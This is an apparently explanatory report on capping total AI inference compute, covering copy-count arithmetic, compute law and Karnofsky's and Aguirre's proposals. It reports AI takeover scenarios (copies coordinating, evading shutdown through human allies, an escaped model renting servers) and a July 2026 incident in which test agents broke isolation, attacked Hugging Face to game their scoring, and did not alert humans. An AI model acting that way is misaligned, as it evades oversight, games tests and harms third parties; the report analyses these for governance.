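# Limits on total AI inference compute for developers and states

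## What a deployment-compute budget would limit

A deployment-compute budget is a cap on the total computing power that an AI developer or country may use to run AI models, counting every copy of every model. A developer under such a budget could still build a model of any ability and use it for any task, but could not run as many copies at once as its chips would otherwise allow, so it would have less machine labour. Governments and researchers have mostly looked instead at the computing power used to build a model, the computing power behind one AI system, or the number of advanced chips in a country. How a deployment-compute budget compares with these depends on what it counts.

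### Training, inference and copies

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, use computing power ("compute") for training and inference. Training builds the model, first through pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) in a very large body of text, and then through post-training, in which developers refine the model using human or automated feedback. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' questions, one token at a time. A developer trains each model once, but inference compute grows with every question users ask.

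The unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which the JOLT Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology explains as one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, between two numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. Analysts usually express chip speeds in "H100-equivalents," relative to Nvidia's H100 AI chip. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1,000 trillion operations a second, for one H100.

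A model copy is one running instance of a model that works on its own stream of tasks. All copies share the same weights, the numbers set during training, and one group of chips usually serves many copies together. A copy is therefore a unit of account that doesn't correspond to a separate piece of hardware.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes the lifetime compute of an AI system as roughly

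C ≈ N × D + C(post-training) + d × N × I

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions the model answers and I the number of tokens in each answer. The formula leaves out exact coefficients. It treats one token as costing about N operations, since each weight enters the calculation about once. For a model of about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Ord puts N at 10^12, D at 10^13 and I at 10^3. Pre-training then takes 10^25 FLOP and one answer takes 10^15, so inference overtakes pre-training after ten billion answers. Commercial frontier systems, Ord adds, apparently do usually pass that point.

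Anthropic's accounts are compatible with Ord's claim, though they seem to contradict it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent at most 27% of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Ord compares the use of one model with that model's own training, whereas these estimates compare all paying customers with all research, including work on models that Anthropic has yet to release.

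Internal deployment, in which a developer runs its own models for its own work, is also inference, and it deserves more attention than its place in the accounts suggests. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai (2026) reported from an amended filing that the value of this use at list prices rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock pay. Some of this use generates and processes training data, which could count as inference because a finished model is running, or as training because the output goes into a new model. In a revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord interprets the European Union's AI Act as counting inference during training as training compute. A deployment budget that followed the same rule would let a developer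 run any number of copies as long as their output fed a training run. A budget that exempted all internal deployment would leave out use that, according to Anthropic, continuously accelerates its development of new models.

### Four designs

A deployment-compute budget could cap either a yearly total or a rate, and it could apply to either a developer or a state, which gives four designs.

Barnett distinguishes between limits on total compute and limits on its rate. A FLOP cap limits the number of operations an actor may use in a period, and a regulator could reset it at intervals. Barnett's example is 10^21 FLOP a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips an actor may own and use, for instance to 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, or five H100s. Barnett was discussing research, with quantities far below those in a deployment budget, but the distinction also applies to deployment.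 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, likewise allows for thresholds in FLOP or in FLOP/s.

A yearly limit on total compute lets the developer choose when to use it. If a developer's allowance would keep 2.4 million copies running all year, a developer with enough chips could instead run about 29 million copies for one month and none for the rest of the year. A cap on the rate of compute use would prevent this surge, so it is the better choice if the concern is how many copies act at once. However, the developer would lose any allowance it left unused on a quiet night, whereas a yearly total would let it use that allowance later.

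A cap on the rate of inference also differs from a cap on hardware, even when the numbers are the same, because a hardware cap counts chips whether they train models, serve customers or stand idle. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an inspector can verify a cap on ownership by collecting declarations and then checking that no large undeclared clusters exist. To verify a rule on large-scale deployment, the inspector must also establish how much compute went to deployment and how much to everything else.

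A deployment-compute budget could apply to developers or to states. A cap on a developer covers its chips in every country, but not the chips of others who run its models. This gap is small if the developer keeps the weights to itself, but large for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A hundred firms could each stay under the limit while together exceeding it many times over. A cap on a state covers the combined use of its ministries and private companies. The state must then divide its allowance among them, and the agreement needs a rule on remote access, where users rent chips in another country. Emissions trading is one precedent for dividing the allowance. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a scheme for AI, though its aims are efficiency, access for academics and smaller companies, and lower environmental cost.

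Few proposals contain anything like a deployment-compute budget. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include reporting of compute use and two include caps on chip production, but the comparison lists no cap on total inference. This is weak evidence, because the comparison is about enforcement and leaves aside the rules the parties would agree to. But numerical limits on running compute, such as the example limit of 10^20 FLOP/s in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, apply to a single AI system.

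### How many copies a budget allows

Four quantities determine how many copies an operator can run at once:

copies = (chip capacity × share used for inference × utilisation) ÷ compute per copy

Chip capacity is the combined peak speed of all the operator's chips. Utilisation is the share of that peak spent on useful work. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for customer requests. Compute per copy is the number of operations one copy uses per second, which equals FLOP per token times tokens per second.

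As an illustration with assumed numbers, a hypothetical developer has a million H100-equivalents, or 10^21 FLOP/s at peak. (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025.) The developer uses 60% of its capacity for inference, at 20% utilisation, which leaves 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s of useful work. Its model needs 10^12 FLOP per token, which is Ord's rough estimate for a GPT-4-level model, and each copy generates 50 tokens a second. Each copy therefore uses 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the developer can run 2.4 million copies at once.

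A copy can run all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 employees work in 40-hour weeks, so 2.4 million copies would be equivalent to about 10 million employees. That figure holds only if each copy works as fast and as well as a person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could later run "millions" of copies, which is consistent with the example, but he has also put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times that of a human. At those speeds, the 10 million would become 100 million to 1 billion. No other assumption in the calculation changes the result as much. It is also uncertain whether so many workers in parallel would get proportionately more done.

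Over a year, the developer's useful inference is about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 380 times the pre-training compute of Ord's GPT-4-level model. If the cap instead counted the operations that the same chips could have performed at peak speed, the total would be 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP. Counting peak capacity would let a developer double its copies by raising utilisation from 20% to 40% without increasing its counted compute, whereas counting operations performed would not. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption varies and the others are held fixed.

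| Change to the example | Copies | Full-time workers, at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 10 million |
| Inference takes 44% of capacity | 1.8 million | 7.4 million |
| Inference takes 27% of capacity | 1.1 million | 4.5 million |
| Utilisation doubles to 40% | 4.8 million | 20 million |
| Each task takes 10 times the compute | 240,000 | 1 million |
| Each task takes 100 times the compute | 24,000 | 100,000 |

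The 44% is one estimate for OpenAI that Transformer cites. The 27% is an upper bound on the share Anthropic uses to serve customers, which understates inference because it excludes internal deployment. Nobody outside the companies can estimate the inference share precisely.

If a cap limits useful inference compute to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the number of copies times the compute per copy cannot exceed that figure. A developer that gives each task 100 times the compute to get better answers could finish tasks as quickly as before, but only by running 24,000 copies at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each. It could instead keep all 2.4 million copies running at 50 tokens a second, but each would take 100 times as long to finish a task. Ord notes in a footnote that the amount of human-equivalent work per day falls by the same factor either way.

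A budget would limit the total volume of an operator's work but barely limit what it can do on one chosen task. If the developer in the example gave a single problem 100,000 times the usual compute, that one copy would use 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 4% of the allowance, leaving enough for nearly 2.3 million ordinary copies. An operator with only a few important problems would therefore hardly be constrained.

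### Inference scaling

The tradeoff between running more copies of a model and giving each copy more compute became a practical matter in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better the longer it reasons. Developers call this inference scaling. Until then, the main way to improve a model had been a larger training run. Ord considers what changes if the extra compute goes into deployment instead. A developer that has just trained a frontier model can use its many chips to run that model, and the number of copies they support determines how much the model affects the world when it is first deployed. If the model needs 100 times more inference compute per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally able model that gained its ability through pre-training. The first systems to match human workers might then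 cost more than the workers, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study the systems before they changed the economy.

In that case a shortage of chips would for a while have the same effect as a deployment-compute budget. A budget on deployment alone would also encourage developers to move compute into training. Ord offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. By that rule, a developer would need about 27 times the inference per task to match a pre-training run ten times larger, and under a fixed budget could run only one copy for every 27 it ran before. If it did the larger training run instead, the standard recipe would split the tenfold increase in compute evenly between more weights and more data. The model would have about 3.2 times as many weights and use about 3.2 times as much compute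 per token, so the developer could keep nearly a third of its copies. Ord warns against relying on the rule of thumb, and the studies behind it give values from 0.5 to 1, but the larger training run leaves the developer with more copies anywhere in that range.

The fall in the number of copies may also be temporary. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, alternating a compute-heavy search through possible moves with training that taught the network to do without the search. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models, and in the October 2025 version he gives as one reason for doubt that no laboratory had been seen to succeed with it. If it does work, the heavy inference would take place during training, where a deployment-compute budget would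 not cover it, and the developer could run as many copies of the final model as before because each would need little compute.

Inference scaling creates a different problem for rules that select models by their training compute. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. (The rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer, 10^26.8.) A regulatory threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would miss this model. Ord writes that such thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a threshold that took inference into account would depend on what each user did with the model. However, current methods of inference scaling reach plateaus beyond which more compute adds nothing, and getting past them takes research. The plateaus are moving higher. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as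 much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord has also softened his view since the first version of the essay, in which he wrote of "breaking" governance by compute thresholds. In the October version he writes of complicating it, and says thresholds may still be worth keeping because models with large training runs also gain from extra inference and are likely to remain the most capable.

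### The law on training and on inference

Existing thresholds impose no duties based on inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveys three regimes, all of which base their thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act, now in force, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The United Kingdom has a non-statutory code with comparable benchmarks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that policymakers who leave inference out of their measures risk underestimating a model's real-world impact.

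Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out what the Act demands of the most advanced models, does require developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk. This affects how thoroughly a developer tests a model, but doesn't limit how many copies it can run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a further trigger in the American order, for data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. That trigger was based on the speed of the hardware and didn't limit its use.

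Ansari's comparison omits the American states, but they follow the same pattern. California, New York and Illinois, whose governor signed its act on 6 July 2026, all define a frontier model by training compute above 10^26 FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating how models are run. It requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't limit how much they run their models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In Europe, the amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems and left those on general-purpose models in place, Mondaq's *EU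 AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reported. Several US federal bills would require audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, but none had become law when the lawyer Jonathan Tam reviewed them in *United States* in November 2026.

Proposals made late in the year also targeted the model and its training. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier of ability, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and that his company now favoured a threshold of 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic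 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A lower training threshold would cover more models but would not limit the use of any of them.

Anthropic's leaders have come nearer to the subject when discussing internal deployment. Amodei's proposed federal rules, summarised in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), would require a developer to assess risks before using a new model within the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, went further in a reply to Pachocki, which IT之家 covered in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). He said developers should delay a frontier model's internal deployment for a time before using it to build its successor. During the delay, that would amount to a budget of zero for that model, with no limit on how many copies of older models the developer ran.

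## The argument that many copies are a danger in themselves

The case for capping total inference starts from the number of copies at work, whereas training thresholds, capability tests and delays before internal use all apply to the model itself. If one copy can do a skilled person's job, an operator with enough chips has the equivalent of millions of skilled workers. A workforce of that size could do great harm even if no copy were cleverer than a human expert.

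### From one training run to a population

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Other writers on AI takeover, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that could hack computers across the world, manipulate people and invent decisive weapons. Karnofsky instead assumes AI systems that can do roughly what a person could do working remotely from a computer, and asks what would happen if there were a great many of them.

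To count them, he supposes that the computing power that trained a model is then spent on running copies of it:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy. The compute used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year (about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds). That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

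The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out two things that would raise the total. Copies can work all week, so 300 million of them would match about 1.3 billion full-time workers. The number that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. If the chips needed 100 days for the 10^30 FLOP, they could then run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

The inputs are much less certain. Karnofsky took them from the "biological anchors" report, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train and run a "transformative" AI system. To describe a world in which such a system arrives around 2036, he assumed that running it takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the compute the report expected to be available by then. If each copy instead needed the report's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same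 training compute would run about 32 million copies. Karnofsky adds that using the report's central figures throughout would give more copies than he claims, but at a later date.

Today's models are far smaller. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy uses 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, as in the earlier example of a developer with a million H100-equivalents, 10^26 FLOP would run only about 63,000 copies for a year. That developer runs 2.4 million, because it uses 38 times as much compute on inference in a year as it would on a training run of that size. For present models, the number of copies depends on the whole stock of chips, and Karnofsky's division understates it. A rule that kept models small wouldn't reduce the number of copies, because smaller models use less compute per token and the same chips would run more of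 them.

Karnofsky expects the first population to grow. Copies that do human-level work can earn money to rent more hardware, and they can research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, call this prospect an AI "population explosion". Karnofsky thinks it could end in a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

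Karnofsky's argument assumes that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the question of why they would for later essays. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that a large population of AIs would probably find places safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting human allies who own property and rent computers for it. The population could also appear to keep working for a company while pursuing its own ends.

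Another reply is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky thinks this reply fails if the AIs of different owners cooperate, because the outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. If he is right, a cap on each developer is the wrong kind of limit, because it leaves the total number of AIs unlimited.

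Dario Amodei's version of the argument depends on the copies' ability as well as their number. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that can work separately or together, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Amodei asks the reader to imagine advising a major state on national security when 50 million such people appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He would worry that the country might be hostile, that terrorists might use its people, or that a dictator or a company might use it to dominate the world. He adds that even a peaceful country could put people out of work on a huge scale.

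The 50 million is an illustration. Five million copies working at ten times human speed would be equivalent, as would one million at fifty times. The size of the workforce is proportional to the speed, and Amodei isn't consistent about the speed. He gives 10 to 100 times in his definition and "hundreds of times" in the analogy, then in the same sentence allows the country ten actions for each of ours. His picture also supports a total cap less directly than Karnofsky's does, because a limit on model capabilities would already rule out a genius. The distinctive argument for a total cap is about copies that such a limit would individually allow.

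### Estimates from existing hardware

Several researchers have estimated the workforce from the chips that companies have or will soon have. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of Epoch AI, did this for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. They first estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day, using two methods. The first started from OpenAI's roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second started from ChatGPT's messages, perhaps 4 billion a day of about 4,000 tokens each. Other uses added a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Their median estimate was 19 trillion.

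Denain and colleagues then estimated how many tokens correspond to a human working day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and on that basis OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. They combined the methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

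That interval spans a factor of 750, so the median means little by itself. The published text also contains two slips, neither of which affects the method. Its summary gives "tens of millions" of workers where the calculation gives 7 million. It also describes an older estimate as 500 times smaller, when it is about 70 times smaller. That estimate, about 100,000 workers, comes from dividing OpenAI's compute by that of a human brain. The 10 million workers in the earlier example fall well within the interval. That example assumes that a copy producing 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour, works as fast as a person, which is reasonable for software tasks.

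OpenAI has grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, forecasts of OpenAI's power supply for the end of 2026 suggest that its computing capacity will grow about fourfold that year. If the share used for inference and the compute per worker stayed the same, 7 million workers would become 28 million.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world's supply of chips could run at once. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task with tools, without a person directing each step. The paper counts the AI chips that manufacturers could build from the high-bandwidth memory shipped between 2025 and 2027, since memory is the part in shortest supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the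 most capable models, or billions using efficient open ones. These totals assume that all the chips run agents, and Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware.

The *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. It equated that speed with 500 words a second, which implies that people think at 600 words a minute. If people think at 380 words a minute, the figure Denain and colleagues used, the copies would be nearly 80 times as fast as a person.

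| Hardware | Copies at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of a 10^30 FLOP training run, spent over a year | 300 million | 1.3 billion |
| OpenAI's inference chips, autumn 2025 | Not estimated | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| 6% of a leading company's compute, end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed | 210 million |
| All chips from memory shipped 2025–2027, frontier models | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 700 million |
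| The same chips running the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

For a cap on states, the relevant figure is each country's share of the chips. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the new chips were divided in the same proportions, those in the United States could run 24 to 123 million frontier agents and those in China 3 to 17 million.

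None of these figures measures how many people AI could replace. Denain and colleagues limit theirs to tasks that AI can already do, and Li and Bye compare only hours. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. So the copy Karnofsky assumes, one that can do more or less any remote job, does not exist yet, although the chips for a very large workforce already do.

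### Harms that grow with the number of copies

A total cap prevents a harm only if the harm takes more copies than the cap allows. Suppose a regulator cut the developer in the earlier example to a tenth of its inference, a severe restriction for a large AI company. The developer would still have 240,000 copies, equal to about a million full-time workers. For each harm, the question is whether 240,000 copies would be enough to cause it. The fleet sizes below are rough calculations with assumed numbers, meant only to show the scale.

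A large fleet would be useful for attacking many computer systems at once, since human hackers are scarce and must choose their targets. If ten copies took a week to break into one organisation, 240,000 copies could attack 24,000 organisations a week, or more than a million a year. Attacking the thousand most important would take 10,000 copies one week. The cap would restrain only an attacker who wanted to reach nearly every small business. It would also restrain defenders, who may need the copies more because they have to check every system, while an attacker needs to find only one weak one.

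Copies of an AI system can work continuously, which makes a fleet of any size more productive. They need no handover between shifts, and they can act at night and at weekends, when fewer people are watching. Any compute budget set for a large developer would be far too high to prevent continuous work.

Mass persuasion needs little compute. If an operator wanted a half-hour conversation with each of 100 million people over a month, and the model wrote 4,000 tokens in each, about 3,000 copies could produce the required 4 × 10^11 tokens. Allowing ten times as much compute, to cover reading the replies and reasoning about them, raises the number to about 30,000 copies, an eighth of the capped developer's allowance. A total cap therefore wouldn't prevent the attempt, though the conversations might not change many minds.

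AI research needs few copies compared with the number a large company could run. Denain and colleagues put the combined staff of the leading AI developers at around 10,000, so 1% of OpenAI's estimated 7 million digital workers would outnumber them seven to one. The copies doing research in the *AI 2027* forecast need 6% of their company's compute, so a cap at half the company's usual inference could leave its research untouched. How much the copies would speed up research is disputed. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of dividing the work and recombining the results could limit the progress of even millions of virtual researchers. A government that wanted to slow AI research would do better to directly limit the inference used for research.

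In all these cases, an operator short of compute could protect the project it cared about and cut something else, most likely low-priced services for customers.

A total cap does more against harms that come from sheer volume, most plainly the replacement of human workers. Denain and colleagues estimate that a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour, at $50 to $100, would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. A company that saves that much on each task will give the model as many tasks as it can find, and a cap on total inference limits how many the model can do. With 240,000 copies working at human speed, the developer could replace at most about a million full-time workers, however little it charged. To protect workers as a group, the cap would have to cover the whole industry.

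A seizure of power falls between these cases. Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers, police officers, officials and other people who can refuse. Tom Davidson and co-authors argued in 2025 that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, said in an interview with Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". The world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees, and matching their hours would take 500,000 copies at human speed, which a cap of 240,000 would prevent. But at ten times human speed, 50,000 copies would be enough, and a plotter might need to replace only the officers and analysts in a position to stop the plan. Software can't physically arrest anyone, though Amodei points out that the copies could take over existing robots or speed up the building of new ones.

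Compute limits are also hard to enforce on a country's own leader. A government can hold a company to its compute budget, which would keep the company's executives from assembling a private AI workforce to rival the state's. But no domestic regulator could hold a head of government to a budget during a coup. Other states might be able to, if an agreement capped national totals and they could detect the violation in time.

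Shared flaws are a separate danger, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same circumstances, whereas employees make different mistakes. Suppose a million copies each have a one in a thousand chance of behaving dangerously on a given day. If their failures are independent, about 1,000 copies will fail each day, rarely many more or fewer, and the operator can plan for that. If one circumstance triggers them all, the average is the same, but all million fail together on about one day in a thousand and none fail on the other days. With 100,000 copies, a tenth as many would fail together, but just as often.

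A total cap therefore helps in proportion to the cut, as long as it removes the copies that could do the most damage. A thousand copies in charge of power stations could do more damage than a million answering customers, but a budget in FLOP distinguishes them only by the compute they use. A cap on each developer might also help indirectly by sending customers to rival companies whose models have different flaws. Kokotajlo worries that this variety will be missing. With one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models, he counts "basically 10 minds" making most decisions.

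### Copies that act together: the Hugging Face incident

The harms above mostly assume that someone directs the fleet. Karnofsky's scenario requires copies that organise themselves, and a large group did so in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models with tens of thousands of agents, and meant each agent to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days.

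About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were looking for a general way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the scoring worked.

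Together the agents reached milestones that, in METR's judgement, none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. One became a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. The newsletter Platformer reported that three to six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July.

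This is good evidence that copies can form a large working group without anyone asking them to, even when they have separate tasks and their developer intends them to stay apart. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". The incident is weaker evidence that the danger grows with the number of copies. Nobody ran the same test with 100 agents or with 10,000, so we can't tell how many the attack needed. The agents were also advanced models that OpenAI had set to hacking, including an internal model it describes as highly persistent, so the incident is little evidence of what weaker models would do.

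METR's investigation used the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which left out a small fraction of the activity. It relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but METR says nothing important to the conclusions is missing except where the account notes it.

A total cap would have made little difference because the group was small. At 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, 1,200 agents need 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s of useful compute, or about 300 H100s at 20% utilisation. Even if each agent used 100 times as much, the group would need 30,000 chips, about 6% of what Denain and colleagues thought OpenAI had for inference in 2025. A developer limited to a tenth of its usual inference compute could still run a group that size. Effective isolation, or a limit on how many agents can take part in one project, would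 have made more difference.

Fleets larger than this are already routine inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents on one of its internal platforms, 25 times the number that found each other in the OpenAI test. Assuming the same compute per agent, they would need about 7,500 H100s. The number of agents on a platform isn't evidence that they cooperate or misbehave, but it does indicate how much larger a group could become if they did.

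### Small fleets and idle chips

Karnofsky's essay also gives an argument against relying on a cap. In an appendix, he considers a world where people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power, which is close to what a strict deployment budget would do. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who called it "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI that escaped its operator's control could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit human allies and earn money to rent more. To an outsider, it might look like a group of people renting servers for financial trading. Karnofsky considers this world in many ways more dangerous than one full of AIs, because the escaped system would have little competition for server space.

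The objection is strongest against a cap on use that leaves the chips in place. In the example, a developer cut to 240,000 copies would still own hardware for 2.4 million, and an intruder or an escaped model that got control of the idle machines could increase the number of copies tenfold at once. A cap on hardware would be safer on this point, because the developer could run the same 240,000 copies but would have no spare capacity.

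A budget would still be of some use against a model that escapes and copies itself. To enforce it, a regulator would need to track how much inference each operator runs, including on rented chips, and the escaped copies would add use that no one had declared. Whether anyone noticed would depend on the quality of the records. The budget would not directly limit the escaped copies, since nothing would make them comply with it.

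### A number for the total

No published proposal seems to put a number on the total inference a developer or a state may use. Karnofsky's essay asks whether a large population of AIs could win, but he does not propose a cap or say how large a population is acceptable. Estimates of actual use are becoming available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) breaks down the compute of five of the largest developers into research, training and inference. These estimates would give a regulator a rough starting point for a developer's cap, but little guidance on where to set it.

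Karnofsky's comparison with the human population suggests one way to choose a limit. He is alarmed by a population equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age people. A more cautious limit might be 1%, or 50 million full-time workers, the size of Amodei's imaginary country. About 12 million copies running at human speed could do that much work. They would need 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s of useful compute, or 3 million H100-equivalents at 20% utilisation. This limit would apply to the whole world, whose chips already exceed it. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Five developers like the one in the example would use up the allowance.

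Such a cap would hold back the mass replacement of workers and the growth of a "virtual economy", but it would still allow 10,000 groups the size of the one that formed in OpenAI's test. A cap low enough to rule out even one such group would leave each developer about 300 chips, too few for any commercial AI service.

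## Limiting each AI system instead of the total

Under a total cap, a developer could still put all its remaining copies to work on one project. A per-system limit would prevent this by capping the compute that any one AI system may use. It would limit the size of each group of cooperating copies, but the operator could run as many groups as its chips allow. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a detailed version in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues that governments should block the development of AI that acts on its own and matches or exceeds people across most mental work. He is most concerned about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

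### Aguirre's two limits

*How to not build AGI*, the essay's chapter on policy, calls for two hard limits. No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any output of an AI model, and no AI system could produce outputs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. An international agency could lower these starting limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe. In March 2025, 10^27 FLOP was more than any developer had used to train a model. It is still more than ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train.

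Developers would also have to report the compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, a rate that takes about 1,000 H100s. At first they would send good-faith estimates each quarter. Eventually each output would carry a cryptographic record of the compute used to produce it.

Aguirre's total applies to every answer a model gives, whereas a training threshold applies once, to the finished model. The total includes the compute used in training and in anything else that contributed to the answer.

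### Counting the compute behind an output

The essay's *Appendixes* explain how to count the compute behind one output, such as a report. The count includes every computation that could have changed the report by giving a different result. Aguirre calls this set the compute causal graph. It contains the inference that wrote the report, the training of the model and the preparation of the training data. If another AI system wrote part of the input, the graph also includes the computations behind that part, and so on backwards. The tracing stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. The count leaves out a computation only when there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

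The total of this graph is the output compute:

output compute = training compute of every model involved + all other computation that fed the output

The inference compute rate measures how fast that total grows from one output to the next:

inference compute rate = compute used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs

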